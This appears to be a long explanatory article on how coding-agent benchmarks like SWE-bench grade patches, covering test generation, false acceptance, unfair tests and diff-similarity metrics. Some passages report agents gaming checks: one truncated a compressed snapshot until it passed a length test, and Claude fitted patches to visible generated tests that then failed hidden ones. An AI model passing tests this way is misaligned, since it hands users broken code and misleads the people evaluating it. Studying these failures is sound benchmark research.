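3. For each target, GPT-4o-mini receives both patches, the relevant code as it stood before either patch, and an example chain from each version. The prompt asks it to compare the patches and then write a test file that passes with one and fails with the other. The model makes ten attempts.
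4. If an attempt doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail with both, the model sees the results from the reference version and rewrites those tests to pass there. It gets two rounds of this.
5. PatchDiff discards tests that exercise anything other than a target function. It runs the rest 20 times on each version and keeps a test only if it passes all 20 runs on one version and fails at least once on the other.

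The task sympy-22714 shows what the tool can find. In Sympy, the algebra library, `Point2D` creates a point in the plane and rejects imaginary coordinates. Sympy also has a mode that leaves expressions unevaluated, and a user reported that in this mode even `Point2D(1, 2)` crashes with a message about imaginary coordinates. The code checks whether `im(a)`, the imaginary part of a coordinate, counts as true. With evaluation off, `im(1)` stays an unevaluated expression instead of becoming zero, and Python treats that expression as true.

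The developer changed the check so that it asks explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero. CodeStory's patch runs the old check only when evaluation is on. Both patches stop the crash in the issue, and the task tests accept both. PatchDiff's model wrote a test that tries to create a point with the imaginary unit, `I`, as a coordinate:

| With evaluation off | Old code | Reference patch | CodeStory's patch |
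|---|---|---|---|
| `Point2D(1, 2)` | error | creates the point | creates the point |
| `Point2D(I, 1)` | error | error | creates the point |

CodeStory's patch removes a safety check that used to work. The fault is hard to spot by reading the two patches, because the reader has to know how `im` behaves in unevaluated mode, but the generated test makes it obvious.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). The team could try two existing test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 of the patches. Neither found any differences, while PatchDiff found differences for 56 of the 133. Across the full set, 68 patches failed the developers' own tests. Wu and colleagues count 45 patches that failed those tests and also showed a difference under PatchDiff, 23 that only failed the tests, and 215 that only showed a difference.

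### A difference is not yet an error

The 29.6% is not an error rate, because a patch can behave differently from the reference patch without being wrong. In step 4, the model is told to adjust its tests until the reference patch passes, so the developer's code determines the expected result even where the issue doesn't specify one. In the `page_number` task, the reference patch catches only a ValueError, so the function still crashes with a TypeError if it receives `None`, Python's empty value, instead of text. Suppose an agent's patch catches both errors and returns page 1. A tool like PatchDiff could easily write a test that separates the two patches, but the issue covers only text, so neither behaviour is wrong.

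Sometimes the reference patch is worse than the generated one. In sympy-23262, the developer fixed a function that omitted the comma in one-element tuples, which Python writes as `(1,)`. The reference patch adds a comma to every tuple, so it turns an empty tuple into `(,)`, which isn't valid Python. LearnByInteract's patch leaves empty tuples alone. Wang and colleagues use the pair to illustrate how similar patches diverge.

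The team therefore inspected a random sample of 77 of the 260 patches. One researcher judged each patch against the issue, the developers' tests and the generated tests, and consulted a second about doubtful cases. They judged 22 patches certainly incorrect (28.6%), 4 certainly correct (5.2%) and 51 uncertain (66.2%).

Half of the 22 incorrect patches fix the reported problem but break something else, like the one for sympy-22714. Six are partial fixes, such as the one for scikit-learn-14496, where a setting that should accept any fraction between 0 and 1 still causes an error for some values. Three contain a harmful extra change, such as a repeated line in django-15104 that puts duplicate items in a list. The last two have plain coding errors in branches that no task test reaches. Running all the developers' tests would have caught 11 of the 22.

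The uncertain patches differ from the reference, and the issue doesn't make clear which behavior is correct. In matplotlib-25311, a user gets an error when saving a figure to a file because the figure includes a canvas, which can't be saved. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas out, so it is missing when the figure is loaded again, while the reference patch keeps it accessible after loading. The user asked only for the error to be fixed, and the inspectors could not say whether a loaded figure needs its canvas.

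Such doubts are common. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers reviewed 189 patches, with five developers judging each one. All five agreed on only 118 patches.

To see why the patches differed, Wang and colleagues split each one into single changes of behaviour and matched those that changed the same thing. In 36 of the 77 cases (46.8%), both patches changed the same behaviour in different ways. In 21 (27.3%), the candidate patch changed behaviour that the reference patch left alone, usually by handling extra situations. In 16, the two patches had no change in common. Only 4 candidate patches differed because they lacked a change that the developer had made. At least in this sample, weak tests let through more additions than omissions. Faulty additions account for 8 of the 22 incorrect patches.

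The estimate for the whole benchmark assumes that the 77 patches are typical of the 260:

```
22/77 × 260       ≈ 74   incorrect patches among those that differ
74 + 23           = 97   adding those that only the developers' tests caught
97 / 877          ≈ 11%  of the patches that passed
97 / (3 × 500)    ≈ 6.5  percentage points of the average score
```

The paper gives 6.4 points in its text and 6.2 in its abstract. This difference is small compared with the possible effect of the 51 uncertain patches, which the calculation counts as correct. If all of them were wrong, the same arithmetic would give 18 points. About 6 points is therefore a cautious estimate, although with only 77 patches, chance alone could move it by a point or two either way.

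### Working towards the tests

Weak tests do more damage when an agent can see them and revise its patch until they pass. Since the task tests are hidden, many agents write their own from the issue. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often patches that pass such tests fail the hidden ones. It used 449 SWE-bench Verified tasks, each with one patch from an existing repair system and one generated test. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the model for both the patches and the tests, 229 patches passed the generated tests, and 50 of these (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) failed.

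Claude then had up to 15 rounds to repair the patches that had failed the generated test. It got another 22 to pass, but 14 of these failed the hidden tests. Of the other 8, one had already passed the hidden tests before the repair. Two tasks that had been solved also became unsolved, so the net gain was five tasks. Hiding the generated test from Claude and giving it only the verdict did not help much. Fourteen patches then passed the generated test, but 8 of them failed the hidden tests.

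Some of these failures are probably valid patches that an unfair hidden test rejected. But 64% of the repaired patches failed, compared with 22% of the original ones, and unfair tests are unlikely to explain such a large difference. More likely, the model fitted its code to the generated test. The same effect appeared when Ahmed and colleagues let Claude see the hidden fail-to-pass tests while it worked. Of the 223 patches that passed those tests, 13 (5.8%) broke existing behaviour that the pass-to-pass tests check. For GPT-4o, it was 22 of 194 (11.3%).

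### Adversarial tests

In March 2026, Yu, Cao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on UTBoost, published *SWE-ABS*, a more aggressive search for gaps in the tests. It tries deliberately wrong patches against a task's tests, then adds new tests to reject them.

First, GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the pull request's tests, and writes more tests. It rewrites any that seem tied to the reference patch, for example by requiring an exact error message. The system then finds nearby lines of code that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and the model adds tests for any of these lines that no test has reached.

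In the second stage, the model makes mutants, which are altered versions of the reference patch that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the reference patch. If a mutant with different behaviour passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes another test to reject it. If a mutant with the same behaviour fails a new test, the model loosens that test.

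The team ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%) across 251 of the 500 tasks, and the average score fell by 14.6 points. The leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place, while the runner-up took the lead despite falling from 77.4% to 65.4%. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI's later audit also found tests that cover too little, the average drop was 16.5 points. Most of the effect came from asking a strong model for more tests. The first batch alone lowered the Verified average by 10.3 points, and the mutants lowered it by about 3 more.

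If all 2,184 patches are wrong, false acceptance on Verified is nearly twice as common as the PatchDiff study estimated. The paper's own leading example is one reason to doubt that they all are. In django-10973, the task is to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. The reference patch converts the password to text first. The original test tries only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, and a new test that tries other kinds of value rejects them. Environment variables do have to be text, so these patches crash on a password stored as a number. But the issue, as *SWE-ABS* summarises it, doesn't mention such passwords, so one could equally say that the new test checks unstated behaviour.

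Yu and colleagues checked for this problem by inspecting the new tests for all 500 tasks. In 53 tasks, some of the tests required behaviour peculiar to the reference patch, despite the two steps meant to prevent it. They revised or removed those tests before computing the results above. They also report results without the 53 tasks: 1,683 rejected patches and an average drop of 11.2 points. So the tasks whose tests had needed repair make up about a tenth of the benchmark but account for almost a quarter of all rejections.

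*SWE-ABS* calls 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks with bad new tests, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject. *SWE-ABS* does not report the second figure. It did examine 100 rejected patches, attributing 47 to logic errors, 35 to incomplete fixes and the rest to smaller kinds of error, and found no valid alternatives among them. The PatchDiff inspectors, working with older patches and a different way of finding them, could not decide about two thirds of theirs. It seems unlikely that the cases in *SWE-ABS* were so much clearer, so the 19.8% is better read as a high estimate.

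### What more tests cost

A patch has to pass every test, so adding tests can only shrink the set of accepted patches. Wu and colleagues stress in their November 2026 audit that whether the newly rejected patches are wrong depends on where the tests' expected results come from. A patch is wrong if it fails a test whose expected result follows from the issue, but if the result was copied from the reference patch, the failing patch may be wrong or may only differ from a choice the developer happened to make.

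Even rare mistakes of the second kind add up, because most patches that have already passed are right. Let w be the share of passing patches that are wrong, d the share of those that the new tests catch, and f the share of valid patches that the new tests reject. Then

```
all rejections                        = w × d + (1 − w) × f
share of rejections that are mistaken = (1 − w) × f / (w × d + (1 − w) × f)
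```

With w = 11%, the PatchDiff estimate, and d = 90%, a generous assumption, this gives:

| Valid patches rejected (f) | All passing patches rejected | Share of rejections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 15% |
| 5% | 14% | 31% |
| 10% | 19% | 47% |
| 50% | 54% | 82% |

In the third row, nearly half of the rejections are mistaken, and the total is close to the one *SWE-ABS* reports. A test suite that never errs would reject the same number of patches if a fifth of the passing patches were wrong, so we can't distinguish the two cases by the number of rejections alone.

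The lowest value of f is achievable in favourable conditions. One study in the audit of Wu and colleagues generated random inputs for 638 patches to Java bugs and took the reference patch's output as the right answer. These tests flagged 274 of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had labelled wrong, and 16 of the 257 they had labelled correct. On closer inspection, ten of those 16 were wrong. The other six were false alarms, caused either by inputs that the program was never meant to handle or by quirks of the reference patch. That puts f between 2% and 3%.

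Tests that today's agents write for whole projects do much worse. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, had agents write tests for 619 tasks and ran them on 82,579 candidate patches that the benchmarks' official tests had already sorted into correct and incorrect. The last column of this table gives the share of tasks where an agent's tests failed on the old code, passed with the reference patch, and got every single candidate patch right:

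| Model | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

The model that caught the most incorrect patches accepted only half of the correct ones. Lu and colleagues had removed the tasks that were easy to write tests for, so these figures cover only the harder ones.

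One of their cases comes from Caddy, a web server, where the task is to let a setting called `default_bind` accept several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test correctly fails on the old code and passes with the reference patch. But it rejects a correct patch because it requires an error when the setting is empty, which is not a requirement in the issue or the official tests. It also accepts a patch that the official tests reject, because it doesn't check the order of the addresses. The issue doesn't specify an order, so that patch may be a valid alternative, and the official tests may be wrong to reject it.

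## Tests written for the task instead of taken from the pull request

A new test is no fairer than one taken from the pull request if its expected results still come from the reference patch. Some benchmark makers therefore still grade with tests but make them depend less on a single commit. They add the details that the tests rely on to the prompt, write the tests from the task description, or try the tests on several correct patches before using them for grading.

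### Adding the missing details to the prompt

SWE-bench Pro still uses the tests from the developer's commit, but adds requirements and interface descriptions to the prompt to make those tests fair. An interface description gives the names, arguments and return values of the functions the tests call. For the `page_number` task, the requirements might state that empty or non-numeric text gives page 1, and the interface description might state that a function `_to_page(text)` returns the page number. T3, the test that imports `_to_page`, would then be fair, because the agent behind Patch A would know about the helper and could easily add it.

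But the list of new functions also shows the agent part of the developer's design. That hardly matters for one small helper, but in a large task the list is close to an outline of the solution. An agent that would have divided the work differently has to follow the developer's plan, so the benchmark can no longer measure how well it plans. The requirements can also reveal edge cases that only a careful programmer would have thought of.

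Whoever writes these additions can therefore leave out too much or reveal too much. When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-bench Pro, they looked for requirements missing from the instructions and for instructions that gave away details of the tests or the solution. An audit of SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks built from pull requests, suggests that avoiding both problems is hard. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes repairs that left the fail-to-pass tests unchanged in all but one task. Only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded, meaning that two models found no leaked solution in the repair and the repaired task then passed the whole audit again.

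The additions also don't guarantee fair tests. The person writing them can overlook a requirement, such as the rule about removing `.app` in the vuls task, and OpenAI found many broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro despite its longer prompts.

### Writing the tests from the task description

Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, released in May 2026, has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages. Epoch AI explains that Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch instead of taking them from pull requests, and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so there should be no public fix for a model to have memorized. An outside check, *Auditing DeepSWE*, tested this for one of the 113 tasks by searching the code, issues and pull requests of the ts-pattern project for the function the task asks for, and found no trace of it.

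Each task has a prompt, a reference solution and a hand-written program that grades candidate patches by what the software does rather than how the code is organised. Whoever writes this program knows that others will solve the task differently, while a developer adding tests to a pull request has no reason to consider other solutions. Each task still has only one reference solution, written by the same people who wrote the tests.

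Datacurve compared its grading with SWE-bench Pro's. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran 10 model configurations three times on each task, for a total of 900 patches per benchmark. A judge model then assessed whether each patch solved the problem, and Datacurve compared the judge's verdicts with the test results.

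| According to Datacurve's judge model | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches that the tests rejected | 24% | 1.1% |
| Wrong patches that the tests accepted | 8.5% | 0.3% |

Datacurve built one of the two benchmarks and had an obvious interest in the result. The rates measure disagreement between the tests and a model judge, so the judge's mistakes appear in the table as test errors. The 900 patches come from only 30 tasks, which makes them weaker evidence than 900 independent patches would be. A single SWE-bench Pro task with a strict test could account for 30 of them.

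The 24% is still believable, since OpenAI and Dan and colleagues later found many unfair tests in SWE-bench Pro by other methods. The low figures for DeepSWE are harder to interpret, because the judge and the tests would agree on nearly every patch if both were right, but also if both missed the same faults.

### Outside audits of DeepSWE

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such faults in patches that passed the official tests. For each patch, an agent running GPT-5.5 splits the prompt into separate requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover. It then reads the patch, writes tests for requirements that the patch may violate, and runs them on both the patch and the reference solution. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the patch fails it. A second agent then checks that the prompt asks for the tested behaviour, without relying on the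 reference solution. In PatchDiff, by contrast, people decide which differences matter.

| Benchmark | Passing patches | Found wrong | Share | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |

One DeepSWE task, for the WebAssembly runtime wazero, involves saving compressed snapshots. The official test checks only that one compressed snapshot is shorter than another. An agent passed it by cutting bytes off the end of a valid compressed file until it was short enough, which made the file impossible to decompress.

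Another task is to add slices with a step to the scripting language ABS, so that `a[::-1] = b` copies the list `b` into `a` in reverse order. The official tests always use a separate list on the right-hand side. When both sides are the same list, one patch overwrites it while still reading from it, so if `a` is `[1, 2, 3]`, `a[::-1] = a` produces `[1, 2, 1]` instead of `[3, 2, 1]`. The prompt doesn't seem to mention this case, but probably no user would want that result.

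Datacurve's 0.3%, however it is counted, implies that fewer than 1% of passing patches are wrong, while Yao and colleagues put the share above 40%. Part of the gap comes from their different standards. Datacurve's judge decided whether a patch solved the problem, and could reasonably have accepted the ABS patch, whereas Yao and colleagues count a patch as wrong if it breaks a single requirement. They also ran code to find faults, many of which a model will miss if it only reads a long patch.

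Their verdicts depend on how a model interprets the prompt, so some of the 1,240 are probably mistakes. But the same procedure found only 7.6% of passing patches wrong on SWE-bench Verified, less than the 11% estimated from PatchDiff, so it doesn't seem to flag patches indiscriminately. The comparison between benchmarks is rougher, because the DeepSWE patches came from several models and the others from GPT-5.6 Sol alone. DeepSWE's tasks are also larger, so a patch has more requirements to miss.

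Even so, hand-written tests are not always thorough. Yao and colleagues did not check whether DeepSWE's tests reject correct patches, and Datacurve's 1.1% remains the only estimate of how often they do. That estimate may well be about right, but tests that check little reject few patches of any kind, so a low rate of false rejections is less impressive when the tests also accept so many incorrect patches.

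### Trying the tests on several correct patches

A more direct way to find strict tests is to run them on correct patches that differ from each other. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to measure how well agents write tests. An agent receives a task and its environment, but not the reference solution, and writes a program that passes or fails any solution. The researchers then run the program on hidden solutions they have already labelled as correct or wrong. The correct solutions are the reference and variants of it, while the wrong ones include partial fixes, near misses and attempts to cheat.

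Of the 222 tasks, 47 come from SWE-bench Verified, with 190 correct and 444 wrong patches. These are the results for some of the 19 models on those 47 tasks:

| Model that wrote the tests | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 79.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.3% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.5% | 95.6% |
| Average of all 19 | 40.2% | 90.6% |

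Every model was better at rejecting wrong patches than at accepting correct ones. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is close to the 50.2% that *SWEPatchTest* (Lu and colleagues) reports for real candidate patches. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in its own system for generating such programs, even though the agent was instructed to make each check as loose as it could while still distinguishing correct patches from wrong ones. For example, a check could test the type of an error and not its message.

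For the task django-11734, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checking program that rejected all four correct patches without running them. The bug concerns `OuterRef`, which lets an inner database query refer to the query around it. The program rejects any patch that edits a file named `__init__.py`. This rule may be meant to stop cheating, but in Django some of these files contain ordinary code, and the developer's fix is in one of them. The agent had tried the program on a fix of its own, but that fix was in `query.py`, so the rule didn't reject it.

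Running the program on the developer's patch would have exposed the mistake. The same check would have caught most of the false rejections that Yin and colleagues analysed. Across nine models, 88% to 96% of them came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. Benchmark makers already run their tests on the reference patch, so they catch such programs.

A test that accepts the reference patch but rejects other good fixes is harder to detect. For example, a rule that the fix for django-11734 must edit `fields/__init__.py` would pass the developer's patch and the other three correct patches in *VerifierBench*, which are surface variants of it and edit the same file. Only a fix somewhere else, like the agent's in `query.py`, could reveal the fault. Checking a test against many rewordings of one patch therefore adds little, because what matters is how different the correct patches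 are.

The SWE-Gym audit uses models to get a variety of fixes. A task counts as having unfair tests only if the tests, when run, reject an alternative fix that the auditing models consider correct. By that standard, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* found unfair tests in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, or 48%. The two auditing models agreed on 963 of these. A project maintainer might turn down some of the alternative fixes, but anyone can inspect the code that failed, so this is better evidence than an opinion about what a test might reject.

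Agents' real attempts are another source of alternatives. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) has 250 tasks in which an agent must find and repair security holes that the researchers planted in real projects. A patch passes if the researchers' attacks no longer work and the software's normal functions still do. While preparing the tests, the researchers had panels of judge models examine patched projects. The judges could build the software and run the tests. People then reviewed the attempts on which the judges and the tests disagreed. Some tests had failed valid repairs because they depended on the structure of the reference patch, so the researchers replaced those checks with checks of behaviour. They added more attacks where the tests had accepted incomplete repairs.

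For instance, if a file server lets outsiders read private files, a structural check might look for a call to a particular sanitizing function. A behavioural check would request a private file and fail if the server sends it. Behavioural checks work well in security because an attack uses interfaces that exist before the agent starts. New features are harder to test this way because a test can't call a function whose name the agent hasn't chosen yet. Either the prompt has to give the name, as in SWE-bench Pro, or the test has to use an existing interface, such as a web page or a command.

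### Separating required from incidental behaviour

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), who work at Tessl, a company that builds tools for coding agents, argue in *Position* that the problem is having a single reference at all. They write that a developer's patch is only a stand-in for what the benchmark should measure, which is whether the agent solved the problem. The tests that come with the patch reflect one way of dividing the code into functions. Grading by those tests is fair only if the task is so tightly specified that the agent has no real choice, and developers' work is seldom like that. Developers also ask agents to design interfaces, choose between architectures and restructure old code. Benchmark makers avoid such work because they select tasks with a clear issue and a clean merged fix.

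The main point is sound. The evidence cited for it is that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the reference patch, but those patches passed, so the figure mostly shows how much variation the tests allow. The audits that found strict tests support the argument better.

Gorinova and colleagues propose replacing tests derived from one patch with tests that accept many kinds of solution. One such test is the property test, which checks a rule on many generated inputs. For `page_number`, one rule could be that any string of letters returns 1, and another that any whole number from 1 to 1,000, passed in as text, returns the same number. Patch A satisfies both rules. Patch B fails the first, as does the patch that handles only "x" and empty text, even though that patch passed all four original tests.

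Another kind, the differential test, compares the candidate patch with several independent implementations instead of one. Suppose the benchmark's author has two more fixes for `page_number`. Patch D accepts only text made entirely of digits and returns 1 for everything else. Patch E works like the reference patch but rounds decimals down.

| Text | Old code | Reference patch | Patch D | Patch E |
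|---|---|---|---|---|
| "" | error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "x" | error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "7" | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| " 7" | 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| "-3" | -3 | -3 | 1 | -3 |
| "7.5" | error | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The implementations agree on the first three rows, so those make safe tests. They differ on the other rows, where a test based on the reference patch alone might reject a legitimate choice. But a behaviour can be required even where the implementations disagree. Patch D breaks " 7", which used to work, and many maintainers would call that a bug. Three programmers can also share a habit that nobody asked for, so agreement doesn't prove that a behaviour is required.

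Someone therefore has to decide, and Gorinova and colleagues suggest that benchmarks with a single reference patch should declare which of its behaviours are required and which are incidental. For the table above, the benchmark's author would have to do this for spaces, negative numbers and decimals. The issue specifies page 1 when text is empty or non-numeric, but "7.5" is arguably numeric, so the correct result for decimals is unclear. The author would also have to think of these cases, which is hard without seeing Patches D and E. A complete declaration would be a specification, and benchmark makers started using merged pull requests largely to avoid writing specifications.

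A short task description has the same gaps, even when it doesn't come from a commit. One DeepSWE prompt asks for output settings such as `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`, where a colon separates the format from the file name. The prompt doesn't specify how to handle a file name that also contains a colon. The reference solution handles such names, but many agents' patches don't, and no official test covers this case. Yao and colleagues blamed the prompt and did not count those patches as wrong.

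A cheaper version of their audit, which reuses the tests written for one patch on every other patch for the same task, suggests that such gaps are common. On DeepSWE, it rejected 1,822 passing patches, but the full audit had found fault with only about half of them. The remaining 920 or so make up almost a third of all passing patches. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified prompts. If they are right, a large share of these remaining patches failed on behaviour that the prompt leaves open.

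Putting the whole declaration in the prompt, as SWE-bench Pro does, tells the agent more of the design. If the author withholds it but tests everything in it, some of the tests will check unstated behaviour. A narrower declaration would cover only what the existing tests check. For each check, the author would point to the sentence in the task or the existing project behaviour that justifies it, and remove any check that has neither. Yin and colleagues recommend much the same for tests written by agents, though they have not measured how much it helps. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test, so reviewing a few dozen tasks this way would take an afternoon. It would have removed T3 and the test for `get_annotation`. It would not reduce false acceptances, because the author never has to consider behaviour that no test checks.

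## Scoring a patch by its likeness to the reference patch

Running tests requires a working installation of the project as it stood before the fix, which is often hard to set up. Diff similarity, usually scored from 0 to 1, needs only the text of the two patches. It takes a fraction of a second to compute and works on any merged pull request, even if nobody can build the project any more.

### Exact match, matching ratio and edit distance

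Exact match is the crudest measure. A patch scores 1 if its text is the same as the reference patch's, and 0 otherwise.

The sequence-matching ratio measures how much two texts share. Python's standard library includes a version in its *difflib* module. It finds the longest run of elements that both texts contain, then does the same with the pieces to the left and right of that run until nothing more matches. The elements can be characters, words or whole lines.

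Token edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turn one text into the other, where each change inserts, deletes or replaces one token (a name, number or symbol). Dividing by the length of the longer text turns it into a similarity:

```
exact match      = 1 if the two texts are identical, otherwise 0
matching ratio   = 2M / (a + b)
edit similarity  = 1 − d / max(a, b)

a, b = lengths of the two texts
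M    = number of matching elements
d    = token edit distance
```

Two more patches for the `page_number` task copy the reference patch with one change each. The first names the helper `parse_page`, and it works. The second catches a TypeError instead of a ValueError, so the page still crashes on empty text and on "x".

| Patch | Works? | Exact match | Matching ratio, by line | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
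| Helper renamed | yes | 0 | 10/14 = 0.71 | 1 − 2/23 = 0.91 |
| Wrong error caught | no | 0 | 12/14 = 0.86 | 1 − 1/23 = 0.96 |

The useless patch scores higher on both graded measures, because the new name affects two lines and the fatal mistake only one.

The matching ratio also depends on details that a paper may not report. According to Python's documentation, the order of the two texts can matter. Comparing "tide" with "diet" gives 0.25, while comparing "diet" with "tide" gives 0.5. If the second text has at least 200 elements, the module by default treats very frequent elements as junk when it looks for matches. In a character-by-character comparison of two long patches, this rule covers spaces and most common letters, so switching it off can change the score.

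### CodeBLEU

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to make the comparison pay more attention to what code does. They started from BLEU, a score for machine translation that measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference, with a penalty for translations that are too short. CodeBLEU adds three other scores to it:

```
CodeBLEU = α·BLEU + β·BLEU_weight + γ·Match_ast + δ·Match_df
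```

- BLEU_weight compares single tokens and gives keywords such as `return` five times the weight of other tokens.
- Match_ast is the share of the reference's syntax subtrees that also occur in the candidate. A syntax tree shows how the parts of a program nest inside each other. The comparison leaves out the names.
- Match_df is the share of the reference's data-flow links that also occur in the candidate. Each link records that one variable gets its value from another.

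The four weights add up to 1. Ren and colleagues first set each to 0.25 but recommend 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which puts most of the weight on structure and data flow.

One of their examples is a function that should return the mean of a list but returns the wrong variable. It scores 95 out of 100 on BLEU and 100 on syntax, and only the data-flow score can detect the mistake. In another example, the candidate differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable. BLEU gives it 75.7 and CodeBLEU 88.0, although a person would give it full marks.

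To test CodeBLEU, ten programmers rated the output of several systems from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). One of the three tasks was fixing bugs in short Java functions, which is the closest to what a coding agent does. The weakest system on that task scored 90 on BLEU and 81 on CodeBLEU, but the programmers rated it 1.4 on average. A small fix leaves most of a function unchanged, so even a failed attempt shares most of its text with the right answer. Comparing only the changed lines keeps this shared text from raising the score.

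On this task, exact match correlated best with the programmers' ratings (0.999), ahead of CodeBLEU (0.979) and BLEU (0.923). Ren and colleagues attribute this to small bugs usually having only one natural fix. CodeBLEU did best on the other two tasks, writing functions from descriptions and translating Java into C#. But these correlations appear to rest on the average scores of only three or four systems per task, so they suggest that CodeBLEU can rank systems in roughly the right order, which is much easier than deciding whether a particular patch is correct.

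### Comparing where the patches make changes

A still looser comparison ignores the new code and checks only where it goes. Rashid, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-PolyBench*, report this alongside the usual test results for 2,110 tasks in Java, JavaScript, TypeScript and Python. AWS, the Amazon division behind the benchmark, describes the scores as precision and recall:

```
precision = places that both patches edit / places that the candidate patch edits
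recall    = places that both patches edit / places that the reference patch edits
```

A place can be a file, a class or a function. If an edit falls inside a function that belongs to a class, only the function counts.

In the `page_number` task, the reference patch edits `page_number` and adds `_to_page`. If the new helper counts as a place, Patch A (the valid alternative) and Patch B (the partial fix) both get a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so the measure can't separate them. Patch C, which also rewrites `page_title`, gets a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1.

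These scores are more informative on large tasks. The average reference patch in SWE-bench Verified edits 2.2 functions and classes, while the average Java task in SWE-PolyBench involves 9.8. If an agent fails such a task, its recall shows whether it at least found most of the code that the developer changed. But about 12% of SWE-PolyBench's reference patches, and 31% of those for TypeScript, change no function or class, so the finer score does not apply to them.

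The file score measures whether an agent edits the same files that the developer edited. VentureBeat describes it as a test of whether the agent can identify the files that need modification, but another fix may not need changes to all the files the developer edited.

| Measure | What it needs besides the two patches | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | nothing | nothing, unless a script first removes comments or spacing |
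| Matching ratio | nothing | how much each difference matters |
| Edit similarity | a program that splits code into tokens | spacing, and how much each difference matters |
| CodeBLEU | a parser and keyword list for the language | names, in two of its four parts |
| Overlap of places | a parser, if it counts functions | all the code inside each place |

### The three patches again

For each of Patches A, B and C, let M be the number of changed lines the patch shares with the reference patch, regardless of order, and let a and b be the numbers of changed lines in the two diffs. The reference patch has seven changed lines.

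| Patch | Changed lines | Shared with the reference | 2M / (a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: valid alternative | 5 | 2 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| B: partial fix | 2 | 1 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| C: reference patch plus an unwanted rewrite | 17 | 7 | 14/24 = 0.58 |

Patch C scores highest by a wide margin. Its ten unneeded lines lower its score below the 1 that an exact copy would get, although it got full marks on the task tests. Patch A loses more because its fix is written differently. Patch C would need 28 unneeded lines for its score to fall to 0.33.

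Patch A scores higher than Patch B only because this version of the ratio ignores line order. A and the reference patch share two lines, the removed `return int(text)` and the indented copy that each patch adds. These lines appear in opposite orders in the two diffs, so *difflib*, which respects order, can match only one of them. That lowers A's score to 2/12, or 0.17, below the 0.22 for Patch B, which still crashes on "x".

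### How often correct patches look different

*How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2019) is the study of 177 correct patches that Wu and colleagues cite in their November 2026 audit. Wang, Wen and colleagues collected patches generated by ten automated repair tools for Defects4J, a set of 395 real Java bugs with the developers' fixes. The tools' makers had labelled 185 patches correct, and 177 remained after a second check, done mostly by 27 undergraduates working in groups of three.

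| Compared with the developer's patch | Patches |
|---|---|
| Same change in the same place | 132 |
| Different change in the same place | 33 |
| Same change in a different place | 2 |
| Different change in a different place | 10 |

Exact match would therefore reject 45 of the 177, or 25.4%. For one bug in the Closure compiler, the developer deleted a three-line `if` block, while a tool called SimFix changed the block's condition so it could never be true. The program behaves the same either way. For a bug in a charting library, SimFix made its change 430 lines away from the developer's.

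Comparing where the patches made their changes would have worked much better. All 12 patches that changed a different place from the developer's patch still changed the same class, and nine of them changed the same function.

The 25.4% is probably too low for today's agents. Bugs that the tools fixed in the same way as the developer needed only 2.3 changed lines on average, while bugs they fixed with a different change in a different place needed 5.7. The median reference patch in SWE-bench has about 15 changed lines. One of the tools was also given the exact location of each bug.

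The study's definition of "correct" lowers the figure further. Wang, Wen and colleagues counted a patch as correct only if it was equivalent to the developer's. This excluded patches that solved the problem but behaved differently in some other respect, so the 45 include only alternatives that differ in code but not in behaviour.

### Verbatim matches as a sign of copying

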